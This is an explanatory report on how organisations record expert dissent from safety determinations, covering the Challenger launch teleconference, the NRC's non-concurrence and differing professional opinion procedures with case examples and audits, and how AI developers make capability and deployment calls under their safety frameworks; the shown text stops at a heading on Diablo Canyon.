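# Recording Dissent in Safety Decisions: Nuclear and Aerospace Procedures and the Practice of AI Developers

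## What a recorded dissent is and what it is for

A recorded dissent is an expert's written disagreement with an organisation's decision that something dangerous is safe enough, kept with the record of that decision. The expert may sign it or stay anonymous. Nuclear regulators, space agencies and the companies that build the most capable AI models all make such decisions, and their own specialists sometimes disagree with them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have had written procedures for handling these disagreements for decades.

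### The teleconference before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA held a telephone conference with Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the space shuttle's solid rocket motors, on whether to launch Challenger the next morning. Thirty-four people took part, in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Most of what is known about the call comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

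Forecasters expected about 26 °F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that stop hot gas escaping through the joints of a booster. Cold stiffens the rubber, so the rings take longer to close the gap. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The worst leak of soot past a joint's first seal had come on the coldest earlier flight, when the O-rings were at 53 °F. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, therefore recommended against launching below 53 °F.

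The managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, did not like this. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled, though he added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. Back on the line, Thiokol's booster program manager, Joe Kilminster, read out a rationale for launching. A NASA manager asked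 whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Kilminster put the recommendation in a one-page fax that only he signed. He wrote that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier mission and might seat more slowly, and he called the temperature data "not conclusive". He did not mention that his engineers had advised against launching and still did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, published that February, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, normally signed the form and had refused. Mulloy testified instead that Kilminster signed all such papers.

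Little of this reached senior managers. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 that night to discuss rough seas where the recovery ships were waiting. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which he considered settled and a matter for his own level. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, asked about it at five in the morning, saw the fax, and understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, heard nothing about the argument before the launch. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and exploded 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

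The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched had they known all the facts. That judgement is hypothetical, and it relies on officials who testified afterwards that they would have objected, which they could be expected to say whether or not it was true. The finding that the people with the authority to stop the launch did not know there was a disagreement is firmer.

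A second objection failed to get through that same morning, for a different reason. Executives at Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, believed that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly, and told their managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood. At the nine o'clock meeting, one of those managers said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal. Rockwell's vice president of engineering later said he had never used the words "no-go". The commission found that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA's handling of the warning and found Rockwell's position ambiguous. Rockwell's position would have been clearer if someone there had been required to write "we object" or "we do not object".

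### Safety determinations, and the two kinds AI developers make

The launch decision was a safety determination, a formal finding that a system does or does not cross a danger threshold, or is safe enough to operate, fly or deploy. The NRC makes one when it licenses a reactor to operate, which requires it to find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. Under the process set out in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* (1987), each project manager and contractor had to sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness before a shuttle launch. For an AI model, the determination usually appears in a system card, the document a developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated three new models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, found that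 none reached that level in AI self-improvement, and judged its safeguards sufficient.

Those labels come from the company's safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic's first framework set out levels of capability, the protections each would need, and a commitment to pause if the protections were not ready in time. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, which top management can approve or reject, and a committee of the board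 oversees the result. These details may change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August.

Under a framework like this, staff can dispute two different decisions. A capability threshold call is a finding about what the model can do. OpenAI made one in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. A deployment call is a finding that the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release. For this call, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then judges how much risk remains.

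An engineer might agree that a model is rated High in cybersecurity but think the safeguards are too weak. A biologist might think the tests underestimated the model's capabilities and have no opinion about the safeguards. The biologist's objection probably matters earlier, because if the model is rated too low, the developer doesn't have to build the stronger safeguards.

### What a recorded dissent is not

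People who disagree with a safety determination can do several things besides recording a dissent, and some of these look much like one. The table shows the usual pattern for each, though organisations vary.

| Act | Who hears it | Can it stop the decision? | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded dissent | The decision-maker, often also higher management | Not by itself, though some procedures hold the decision until someone answers | The objection and any answer, with the record of the decision |
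| Veto | The decision-maker | Yes | A refusal or a missing signature, sometimes without reasons |
| Whistleblower disclosure | An inspector general, regulator, legislator or journalist | Not directly | A complaint, normally separate from the decision record |
| Noncompliance report | Whoever enforces the developer's safety framework | Only if the company finds a breach and acts on it | A claim that the company broke its own rules, and any finding |
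| Assigned devil's advocate | The people in the meeting | No | At most some arguments in the minutes |
| Resignation | The employer, and the public if the person speaks out | No | A letter, if the person writes one |

Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto. The Los Angeles Times reported that NASA policy would have required a postponement if the company had refused to recommend launch. Thiokol's engineers had no such power and did not ask for it. Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. A recorded dissent preserves that right, but the manager can no longer report the decision to superiors as unanimous.

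A dissent is harder to separate from a noncompliance report in practice. A noncompliance report alleges that the developer broke its own safety framework. Anthropic widened its channels for these reports in early 2026 and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. But such a report depends on a rule having been broken. McDonald tried to argue from a rule on the night of the teleconference, saying that he understood the motor to be qualified only down to 40 °F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55 °F. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so on Mulloy's reading there was no rule to violate or waive. The engineers' main complaint was that the judgement was wrong, and a compliance office can do little about that.

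Whistleblower channels have a similar gap. Inspectors general mostly look for waste, fraud, abuse and broken laws, and the head of their council has said that they "are not to settle policy disputes". The quotation comes from *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of internal dissent procedures at six federal agencies by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The review also found that the whistleblower statutes do not always protect people who merely think a policy is mistaken.

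A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because the chair has assigned the job. This can expose a weak argument, but listeners know that the speaker may not believe the objections, and someone who later reads the minutes cannot tell whether any expert was worried. Resigning over a decision is strong evidence that the objection is sincere, but the organisation loses the objector and perhaps the technical argument as well.

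### Reporting a disagreement and resolving it

POGO sorts dissent channels by what the organisation has to do when it receives a message. Staff use a reporting channel to make sure that leaders know of a disagreement which layers of management might otherwise filter out, and the leaders have few duties to investigate or reply. The best-known example is the State Department's Dissent Channel, which was set up in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, wrote that it could charitably be called a suggestion box but was more like a shredder.

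In a resolving channel, someone must investigate the objection and decide who is right. POGO's main examples are the NRC's differing professional opinion program, set up in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the procedure NASA adopted after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Such channels take longer and demand more of senior people. POGO judges them much more likely to lead to identifiable changes. That is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because resolving channels exist mostly where disputes are technical, and it may be easier to settle whether a seal works in the cold than whether a war is going well.

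Either kind of channel could have helped on January 27. A reporting channel would have got the engineers' view to Aldrich before morning. A resolving channel would have required someone other than Mulloy to examine the temperature question, but the launch was about twelve hours away, so an investigation lasting weeks would have helped only if the countdown had stopped for it.

### Four purposes of a record

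The most obvious purpose of a recorded dissent is to inform whoever makes the decision. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* (2016), a short safety message to staff, acknowledges that in some of the agency's accidents people held "technically sound differing views" that decision-makers never heard. Writing the view down helps because a spoken objection changes as others pass it on. Thiokol's "do not launch" reached Lucas as a concern that had been thoroughly discussed and resolved.

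Recording a dissent can also force someone to give a reasoned answer. During the teleconference Boisjoly had to admit that he could not quantify his worry, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75 °F had also leaked soot. Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, whereas before it had always had to prove that the motor was ready. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, showed why this was absurd when he questioned Boisjoly. Even on Challenger's last flight five of the seals held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. It was possible, though, to check whether seal damage was more common on colder flights. All four flights with O-rings at 63 °F or below had shown heat damage to the seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66 °F or above. The managers compared only the flights with damage, and the pattern disappears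 in that smaller set. A duty to reply in writing might not have led anyone to chart all the flights, but it would have given one named person the job of explaining why temperature did not matter.

Later reviewers also need the record. The Rogers Commission had to reconstruct the evening from participants' memories, which conflicted. One Marshall manager had understood a call that afternoon as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, who was on the same call, had not. Hardy took a remark by McDonald as support for launching, although McDonald argued for delay throughout the caucus. NASA agreed to record its main pre-launch meetings, as the commission recommended, and to publish formal minutes. It also had contractors reaffirm their readiness in writing the day before launch, though another signature would not have helped with Challenger, because Kilminster signed willingly.

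The last purpose is to protect the dissenter. A dated statement shows what someone said and when, which makes it harder for a manager to claim later that the person never raised the issue, or to disguise the reason for a punishment. But it also identifies the dissenter to a manager who wants to retaliate. POGO recounts cases in which federal employees say they suffered reprisals for using a dissent channel, and argues for letting people file anonymously. However, an investigator cannot easily put follow-up questions to an anonymous dissenter. The purposes of recording dissent conflict in other ways too. For example, an engineer who expects the public to read a memo may write a more guarded one.

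### Five questions for any procedure

Procedures differ mainly in how they settle these conflicts, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. **Who may file?** Some agencies accept dissents only from their own employees, which would have shut out everyone at Thiokol. Others admit contractors. It also matters whether a person must have worked on the decision, and whether the name can stay off the document.
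2. **Who answers?** It may be the manager who made the decision, a superior, or a panel with no stake in it. Some agencies allow an appeal against the first answer and some do not.
3. **Does the decision wait?** If it does, a single objector can impose a delay. If it does not, the answer may arrive after the launch.
4. **What is kept?** The file may hold the objection in the dissenter's own words together with the reply, or only a manager's summary of both.
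5. **Who can read it?** The possible readers run from one official to the whole staff to the public. Some agencies publish a fair amount about the dissents they receive, and others release almost nothing.

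## Objecting before a document is signed: the US nuclear regulator's non-concurrence process

Before the NRC sends out a letter, a report or a proposed rule, several of its staff have to agree to the text. An employee who disagrees can file a formal objection, called a non-concurrence. Because the agency has not yet issued the document, a manager can still change it without retracting anything.

### What a concurrence means

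The employee who drafts a document sends it to everyone who contributed to it and collects their agreement in a grid of names and dates. Under NRC's *Correspondence Management* (2011), people who concur agree that the technical content in their own area is accurate, that the overall approach is appropriate, and that the document fits the agency's policies in that area. They are not supposed to edit for style. The agency's lawyers must also concur if the document interprets a regulation. The person who signs is responsible for the content. A later edition of *Correspondence Management* moved the detailed instructions into a separate procedure.

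The drafter has to obtain every concurrence on the final version, so a single blank box leaves the package incomplete. The drafter can change the text until the person whose box is blank agrees. That person can also ask to come off the list, which removes the box from the official copy, or can non-concur. A manager may sign the document despite a non-concurrence, but has to know about it first. If the fax recommending Challenger's launch had also needed Boisjoly's and Thompson's signatures, the director of Marshall would have seen that two were missing, unless Thiokol had left them off the list.

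### The interim policy of November 2006

Before late 2006, the NRC had no uniform procedure for non-concurrences, only those its individual offices had set up. Staff could also use the Open Door Policy, which lets any employee ask to meet with any manager up to the chairman, and the differing professional opinion (DPO) program, which covers only positions the agency has already adopted. On November 29, 2006, the executive director for operations, who heads the agency's staff, replaced the office procedures with a single process.

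In that interim version (NRC, 2006), the manager or team leader in charge of the draft, called the document's sponsor, wrote the answer to the objection. The person due to sign the document then reviewed the answer. The sponsor could ask other offices for expertise, but the sponsor's own organisation decided what to change. The records were normally closed to the public, although the objector could ask for their release. The interim policy lasted more than seven years, although the agency had expected it to last about one.

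### Form 757, step by step

The current structure comes from the version of Management Directive 10.158 that the NRC approved in November 2020 (NRC, 2020). Some details may have changed since, because the agency revised its procedures in March 2026 to spend less time on each case (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, Nuclear News, 2026).

To file a non-concurrence, an employee must be the document's author, be on its concurrence list, or be assigned to contribute to it or review it. Contractors and commissioners cannot file. A lawyer representing the agency in a case cannot object to documents about the matters in dispute in that case. Managers may grant other employees' requests to use the process if those employees have specific information that would improve the decision. The process does not cover personnel matters, union bargaining or allegations of misconduct.

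The employee normally has to try informal discussion first, and cannot start the formal process until the document is circulating for concurrence. The employee then tells the supervisor and the document's signer, and usually has five business days to submit Form 757. A program manager checks that the employee is eligible and gives the case a tracking number. The program manager may also bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle the matter quickly. If they do settle it, the employee can withdraw the objection.

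In Section A of the form, the employee describes the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission, and what the agency should do instead. The employee has to sign, so nobody can object anonymously. The NRC asks employees to avoid naming colleagues in their reasons, because naming them could have a chilling effect, where staff come to think managers discourage or punish dissent. The employee also ticks boxes to say whether they want a written evaluation and whether they want management to consider making the form public.

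Section B of the form is for the employee's immediate supervisor, who must read the objection and sign the form. The supervisor has to comment in writing only if the employee has asked for a written evaluation. A supervisor who agrees with the objection can join it in this section instead of filing another form.

Section C of the form records the agency's answer. The manager who decides the case, called the approver, is normally the senior executive one level above the document's signer. The approver picks a coordinator, who summarises the issues and sends the summary to the employee for correction. The coordinator and employee must agree on the summary before the evaluation goes ahead, which makes it harder for management to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee made. The coordinator then writes down any changes to the document and the reasons for the agency's position, in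 enough detail for an independent reader to follow. If nothing changes, the form must include the reason. The approver can send the answer back or ask for revisions to the document, and must sign the form in every case. An employee who declined a written evaluation still gets this review, but may get no written reply.

The signer normally cannot issue the document until the approver has signed Section C of the non-concurrence form. The directive allows the signer to issue it before then in a "rare circumstance," after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. The review has no fixed time limit and follows the document's due date, but managers are supposed to move that date if the objection needs more time, and they may not hold the objector responsible for the delay. During the review, the approver can either pause the document's circulation or let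 it continue. Either way, everyone on the concurrence list must receive the completed form, and people who have already concurred may withdraw, so an objector can win over colleagues as well as managers.

The NRC stores the non-concurrence form with the final document and keeps both for the same length of time. When a document goes to the executive director or the commissioners, the form is enclosed, but the signer decides whether the document's text mentions the objection. An NRC staff paper on changes to reactor inspections did mention one, about how inspectors screen their findings. If the employee later concurs or drops the case, the agency keeps the form but removes every sign of the objection from the document's official copy, so a concurrence page that shows no objection does not prove that everyone agreed from the start.

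The employee has only partial control over whether a non-concurrence form is made public. If the employee says no, the form stays out of the public records system, but most NRC staff can normally read it and anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the employee says yes, management decides whether to release the form and what to remove. A form without a written evaluation stays internal.

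### The BWRX-300 letter, 2025

In September 2024 GE-Hitachi, the developer of the BWRX-300 reactor design, asked the NRC for a legal interpretation of its safety regulations. The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025) records the dispute that followed but omits the exact question, because the agency removed most of the technical content before release. The remaining passages show that the dispute was about safety-related equipment, which has to keep working during and after an accident, and what the rules require for a safe shutdown.

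Managers in the division that licenses new reactors told technical staff to draft a reply. Two senior nuclear engineers, Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan, and a branch chief, Rebecca Patton, would not concur. They thought the reply substantially relaxed a requirement that the NRC had interpreted the same way for about fifty years. In a 17-page memo, they traced that interpretation through a 1975 letter to General Electric, reviews of older plants and later licensing decisions. They checked the precedents GE-Hitachi cited and found that none convincingly supported the company. They also argued that the reply contradicted a decision management had recently made in a similar dispute.

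The objectors' other main argument was that a new reading of a regulation needed formal rulemaking, with public notice and an analysis of costs and benefits, because it affects every plant subject to the regulation, including reactors already operating. They also said that the managers had apparently not assessed whether the public would still be adequately protected. They suggested that companies could apply for an exemption instead.

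Section B added very little. One supervisor wrote that he had no responsibility for the document but supported his employee's participation. Another, Patton herself, wrote that she agreed with the objection, and the third wrote that he had read and understood it.

Greg Bowman approved the agency's answer to the objection on July 14, 2025, about three months after the date on the form. He was deputy director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, according to NRC's *Organization and Functions, Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2025), so he ranked above the division director who was due to sign the letter. An expert from the NRC's research office had assessed the objection for him, and the agency's lawyers had reviewed the letter.

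Bowman concluded that the regulations allowed more flexibility than many plant operators had chosen to use. He saw no need to review the precedents in detail, since companies often adopt stricter criteria than the rules demand, for example to speed up an application. He did not consider the letter a relaxation. The earlier decision, apparently also his, had depended on the circumstances of that case and set no precedent. The NRC would consider future licensing actions for other reactors on their own merits.

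The objectors had proposed edits to the letter during several meetings with the division's managers. Bowman decided that the letter needed no change, and the objectors continued to non-concur.

His point about precedents is good, because past practice can be stricter than the law. But the public part of his answer does not separately address the argument about rulemaking. That argument depends on how the regulation is interpreted, because no rulemaking was necessary if the letter only explained what the regulation already meant. The NRC removed the interpretation, so an outside reader cannot tell who was right, only who objected, which senior manager considered the objection and roughly what he replied.

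### Three paragraphs on a gas-cooled reactor, 2013

In an older case, a non-concurrence did change a document. The Department of Energy and Idaho National Laboratory had sent the NRC papers about a proposed high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, and NRC staff had written an assessment of the licensing issues. Three senior project managers concurred in the assessment, then changed their minds.

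One of the department's papers discussed which accidents the reactor's design should take into account. It referred to the commissioners' 1990 goal of keeping the chance of core damage in conventional light-water reactors below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The project managers found the paper's reasoning about this goal confusing. The goal covers all accidents combined, so each individual accident has to be much rarer than 1 in 10,000. They had noticed the problem earlier but ignored it because the goal hardly applied to gas-cooled reactors. Then, while reading material from a workshop on flood hazards, they found a 2004 decision that seemed to conflict with the paper. They worried that future NRC readers, most of whom knew light-water reactors best, would notice the conflict and trust the assessment less, so they proposed three paragraphs to clear it up.

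Their division director rejected the additions in November 2013. In Section B, their supervisor wrote that the document was "already clear enough" and that the additions did not justify a delay. Other work at the agency, including its response to the Fukushima accident, then forced major revisions and delayed the document anyway. This removed management's main reason for refusing, so managers accepted the first two paragraphs as proposed and the third with some edits. One of the three employees concurred. The other two, Donald Carlson and James Shea, still did not, and their form, also titled NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, does not record why.

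The managers added the paragraphs because doing so no longer took any extra time, and nothing on the form suggests that they had come to see the additions as more necessary. Two records are too few to show how often the process changes a document, but this one suggests that an objection may come late even before a document is signed, because the employees were asking to reopen a text that their supervisor regarded as essentially finished.

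### The Inspector General's audit

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General audited the interim process between February and June 2010. Its report, *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (OIG-11-A-02, 2010), is often dated to 2011 because of the fiscal year in its number. The auditors interviewed every participant they could identify and reach: 17 employees who had filed objections, 14 document sponsors and 12 signers. They also searched the agency's records for completed forms and looked at the objectors' performance ratings.

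They judged the process valuable and found that it generally worked as intended, but many of its users did not understand it. Thirty of the 43 were wrong about their own rights or duties. Some sponsors had filed the form on the objector's behalf, and some had decided for themselves whether it should be public. Twenty-two misunderstood the purpose of the process. Some objectors thought it had succeeded if managers considered their view, and some signers thought it had succeeded if anyone raised one. Thirty-two found the instructions incomplete, for example on how to answer an objection or how long to take.

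The records were also poorly kept. The auditors found 20 forms filed between March 2007 and March 2010 and thought there might be others. A search by the required template found only seven, and the program's managers had no complete list. This was a serious failure because a later investigator cannot use an objection that nobody can find. The agency had put little money into the work. In fiscal 2010, the non-concurrence process and the DPO program shared one and a half staff positions, and the budget for the whole Differing Views Program was $3,000.

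Some objectors said that managers had lowered their performance ratings because they had filed. The auditors confirmed that three of them received lower scores in the next rating period, but found nothing in the appraisals that linked the scores to the objections. These findings do little to show whether managers retaliated, because the auditors did not compare the objectors with colleagues who had not filed, and a manager who wanted to punish someone would probably not say so in an appraisal.

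The audit also could not explain why others had stayed silent, because the auditors interviewed only those who had taken part. Eleven of the 17 objectors were at or above grade GG-15, the top of the ordinary pay scale. Junior staff may have been more afraid to object, or senior staff may review more documents.

The Inspector General made eight recommendations. The NRC should tell staff what it expected of the process, write fuller instructions, finalise the directive by the end of 2011, offer training on demand and keep its list of contacts up to date. It should also gather all the forms in one place, review new ones routinely and assess the process regularly. The agency broadly agreed, but did not finalise the directive until March 2014. That version (NRC, 2014) clarified everyone's role, defined the program manager's job, revised Form 757 and required a tracking number for each case.

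The 2020 revision, which followed a 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects at the agency, moved the approver to the level above the signer. It also let employees discuss open objections in detail at meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, if they coordinated with their managers. Under the 2014 rules, they had to keep the specifics inside the agency.

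### Who gets to object, and who answers

The best feature of the non-concurrence process is that it lets staff object before a document is signed. If Bowman had accepted the objection in 2025, the NRC would have had to rewrite a draft. Accepting it after GE-Hitachi had the letter would have meant withdrawing advice that the company might already have used in its design.

The drawback of this timing is that the process is mainly open to people with a role in the document. An engineer who knows the equipment well but has no such role has no right to file. The NRC has never explicitly given a reason for this limit. It comes closest in the 2014 directive, which describes non-concurrence as "a secondary supporting process for the concurrence process". On this view, non-concurrence is part of the sign-off, so it is for those whose agreement or contribution the document needs. Everyone else can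 use the Open Door Policy or wait and file a DPO.

Limiting objections to people on the concurrence list is reasonable in itself, but managers have a lot of influence over who is on it. The directive forbids them to remove someone to prevent an objection, but has no rule against leaving that person off in the first place. The 2014 version also let people file if reviewing the document was part of their normal job, but the 2020 version dropped that category. In practice, people who are not on the list can still take part in an objection. A fourth engineer, John Lehning, was not on the concurrence list for the BWRX-300 letter, but he helped to write the objection and is named in it.

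The other weakness is that the person who responds to the objection has a stake in the document. The NRC keeps decisions about the text in the signer's chain of command because it holds the signer responsible for the content. It also wants to resolve objections within the document's normal schedule if possible, which an outside panel would probably make harder. Over the years, though, the agency has made people further removed from the draft responsible for the response. The sponsor wrote it in 2006, older NRC instructions for the form made the signer the usual approver, and since 2020 the job has normally gone to the signer's superior.

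This gives the objector a reader who is somewhat more detached but not independent. The approver chooses the coordinator, or can take that role personally, and must also concur in the document. In the BWRX-300 case, both Bowman and the coordinator worked in the office issuing the letter. The expert from the research office gave an outside view, but Bowman decided what to do with it.

Some critics are more concerned about the time and effort that objections take. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, recommends in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) that the NRC keep matching its responses to the safety significance of each case. An objection to three explanatory paragraphs clearly needs less work than one to a disputed reading of a safety regulation. But someone has to decide early how significant an objection is, and if the same management decides, a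 serious objection that it underrates will get a short answer. An employee unhappy with the answer can raise the objection again as a differing professional opinion (DPO), but only after the agency has issued the document.

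## Challenging a settled position: the US nuclear regulator's differing professional opinion program

After the NRC issues a document, an employee can no longer refuse concurrence but can still file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Staff who had no part in the document can also file one, and so can contractors. Normally a panel of NRC experts studies the challenge, and then a senior manager decides it.

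### The reviews of 2000 and 2002

In 1987, seven years into the program, a review found it slow and heavy with paperwork. The agency responded by adding an informal first stage, the differing professional view, which employees had to complete before filing a DPO. Two later reviews found that staff still feared reprisals. In a 1998 survey, only 31 percent of NRC staff believed the process worked properly.

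That survey helped prompt an audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000). The auditors interviewed 59 people involved in cases, including 27 who had filed them. Eleven of the 21 filers with an opinion thought the program was ineffective, and only nine of the 27 believed the agency had addressed their issue directly. Even so, 18 said they would use the program again. One supervisor had refused an employee the time to write a filing. One former employee said that a member of his panel had in effect been checking calculations that the member had done.

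Cases also took far too long. The guidelines allowed 49 days for the informal stage, but averages at the seven offices the auditors examined ranged from 45 to 198 days. The formal stage averaged about 200 days, excluding one case that had taken five years and another that was still open after six. Including those two raised the average above 900 days. The auditors could not establish how many DPOs there had been, because nobody had an accurate list.

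Sixteen of the 27 filers said that some form of retaliation follows a filing. The auditors listed 30 instances of perceived retaliation or chilling effect, but at least 11 of these were complaints about late answers, unfinished cases, or panels that lacked independence or missed part of the issue. These process failures may discourage people, but they are not punishments. Other instances were more serious. Four people said that filing had hurt their appraisals or careers, and three described investigations or allegations against the person who had spoken up. The auditors recorded what staff believed and did not establish whether any manager had retaliated.

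They made seven recommendations, including a central system for tracking cases, more deadlines for the formal stage, and panels that excluded anyone with authority over the filer. The agency mostly agreed, but objected to the word "resolve". It said the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and that the agency should judge it by whether the disclosure was accurate, complete and timely, not by whether filers liked the outcome. This is reasonable up to a point, because a filer can get a fair hearing and still be wrong, but a program could meet that standard for decades without changing any decisions.

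A panel of five managers and a union representative then read all 47 case files since 1994. Their report, the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), found that nobody was in charge of the program. The informal stage had become as formal as the second stage, so employees went through much the same process twice. The 49-day target was too short for complex cases, and filers heard little while they waited.

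The panel recommended a program manager, a single-stage process, an early meeting with the filer, and a limit of 120 calendar days, with rare exceptions. A dissatisfied filer could submit a short written appeal, but no second panel would be convened. The reviewers also wanted the agency to publish a file only if the filer asked, because they feared that routine publication would discourage people from filing. The NRC issued a new directive in May 2004, and its later cases follow this design.

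### From filing to follow-up

The NRC (2023) detailed the process in Management Directive 10.159, which it approved that July. The table lists the directive's time goals, some of which may have changed in the March 2026 revision.

| Step | Who acts | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | Program manager, filer and decision-maker | 10 |
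| Forming the panel | The same people and the director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Panel report | Usually three experts | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy | 30 |
| **Whole case** | | **135** |
| Screening the appeal | Program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement | 5 |
| Statement of views | The original decision-maker | 10 |
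| Appeal decision | The executive director for operations or the Commission | 60 |
| **Whole appeal** | | **77** |

The goal of 135 business days is 27 weeks, about ten weeks longer than the old goal of 120 calendar days. It is also easier to extend. Under the NRC's rules (2015), an office director who needed more time had to ask the executive director for operations. Since 2023, the director of the Office of Enforcement has been able to approve an extension.

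**Discussion and filing.** Before filing a differing professional opinion, an employee normally has to talk to a supervisor or to the managers responsible for the disputed position. Nobody has to keep a record of these talks. The employee then fills in Form 680, giving the agency's position and where to find it, the employee's own view, the consequences if the agency does not adopt that view, and possible alternatives. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and can list preferred panel members. All of this counts as official work, though the employee and supervisor must agree on the hours.

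The program manager screens each issue for eligibility. The disputed position must appear in a signed and dated document, and questions the commissioners are reviewing do not qualify. The program has the same exclusions as the non-concurrence process, and it also rejects issues the agency has already considered unless there is significant new information.

An employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) confidentially but not anonymously. The employee gives an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the program manager, who submits it and passes messages back and forth. This offers more protection than the non-concurrence process, where the objector has to sign. The employee could still be identified, because anyone can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act and colleagues may recognise the argument.

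**Rapid resolution.** As with a non-concurrence, the program manager may first try to arrange a settlement between the filer and the decision-maker. If they settle, the filer withdraws the DPO and the case closes. This saves months of work, but the NRC keeps the files of withdrawn cases internal and does not post them even on its own DPO website. The public may therefore never learn of concessions won this way, so the published cases probably make the program look less influential than it is.

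The panel's chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from another office, and cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. One member should come from the filer's list. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel can consult outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories, on highly specialised questions.

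The panel first asks the filer to agree to a summary of the issues, as the coordinator does for a non-concurrence. The summary sets the scope of the review, and the filer normally has to raise any new issues separately. The panel then reviews records, interviews people and writes its report. The panel should not consider the filer's qualifications or possible motives.

The panel's report does not bind the decision-maker, who normally heads the office that produced the disputed document. So although the panel is fairly independent, the person who can change the agency's position often has a stake in it. The decision-maker must give the filer written reasons. The filer must carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if they still disagree with it.

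An employee has 15 business days to appeal the decision and should point to technical flaws in it. Contractors cannot appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director, or to the Commission if the office concerned reports to it. The original decision-maker responds in writing. The executive director or Commission can conduct the review however they like and need not form a new panel. Their decision is final.

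A decision may require further work even if it rejects the filer's main argument. A separate memo then assigns the tasks, managers set completion dates, and the program manager records the progress. Managers have to tell the filer about delays and the reasons for them. These rules address a failure that the auditors described in 2000, in which an office director accepted a panel's suggestions for improvement and a division director ignored them.

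The directive has no rule that suspends the disputed position during this process. Managers are supposed to act on a filing that appears to involve an immediate danger, but otherwise a reactor can keep running on the terms the filer disputes.

### Who can read the file

While a case is open, the NRC's internal website lists it as pending and gives its subject. Staff can share the summary of the issues within the agency, but only people who need the filing and the panel's report can see them. As with a non-concurrence, the filer may discuss the case at meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, including public ones.

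When the case closes, the program manager assembles the filing, the memo that set up the panel, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers. The agency keeps this file for 30 years and posts it on the internal website. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists the papers from one case, about the agency's plan for closing a long-running safety issue. The papers date from the filing in October 2008 to the decision on the appeal in November 2009, and include emails, task assignments and checklists. Someone who reopened the question years later could follow the argument from beginning to end, which nobody could do for the Challenger teleconference.

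As with a non-concurrence, the public sees a file only if the filer asks and management agrees, or if someone obtains it under the Freedom of Information Act. The filer can ask the agency to remove their name. The decision-maker, whose own reasoning is in the file, makes the final decision on which parts to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. If the file is public, the agency includes a summary in its Weekly Information Report. Any Federal Register notice about a related document must also refer to the DPO, which helps people commenting on a proposed policy to find it.

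### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

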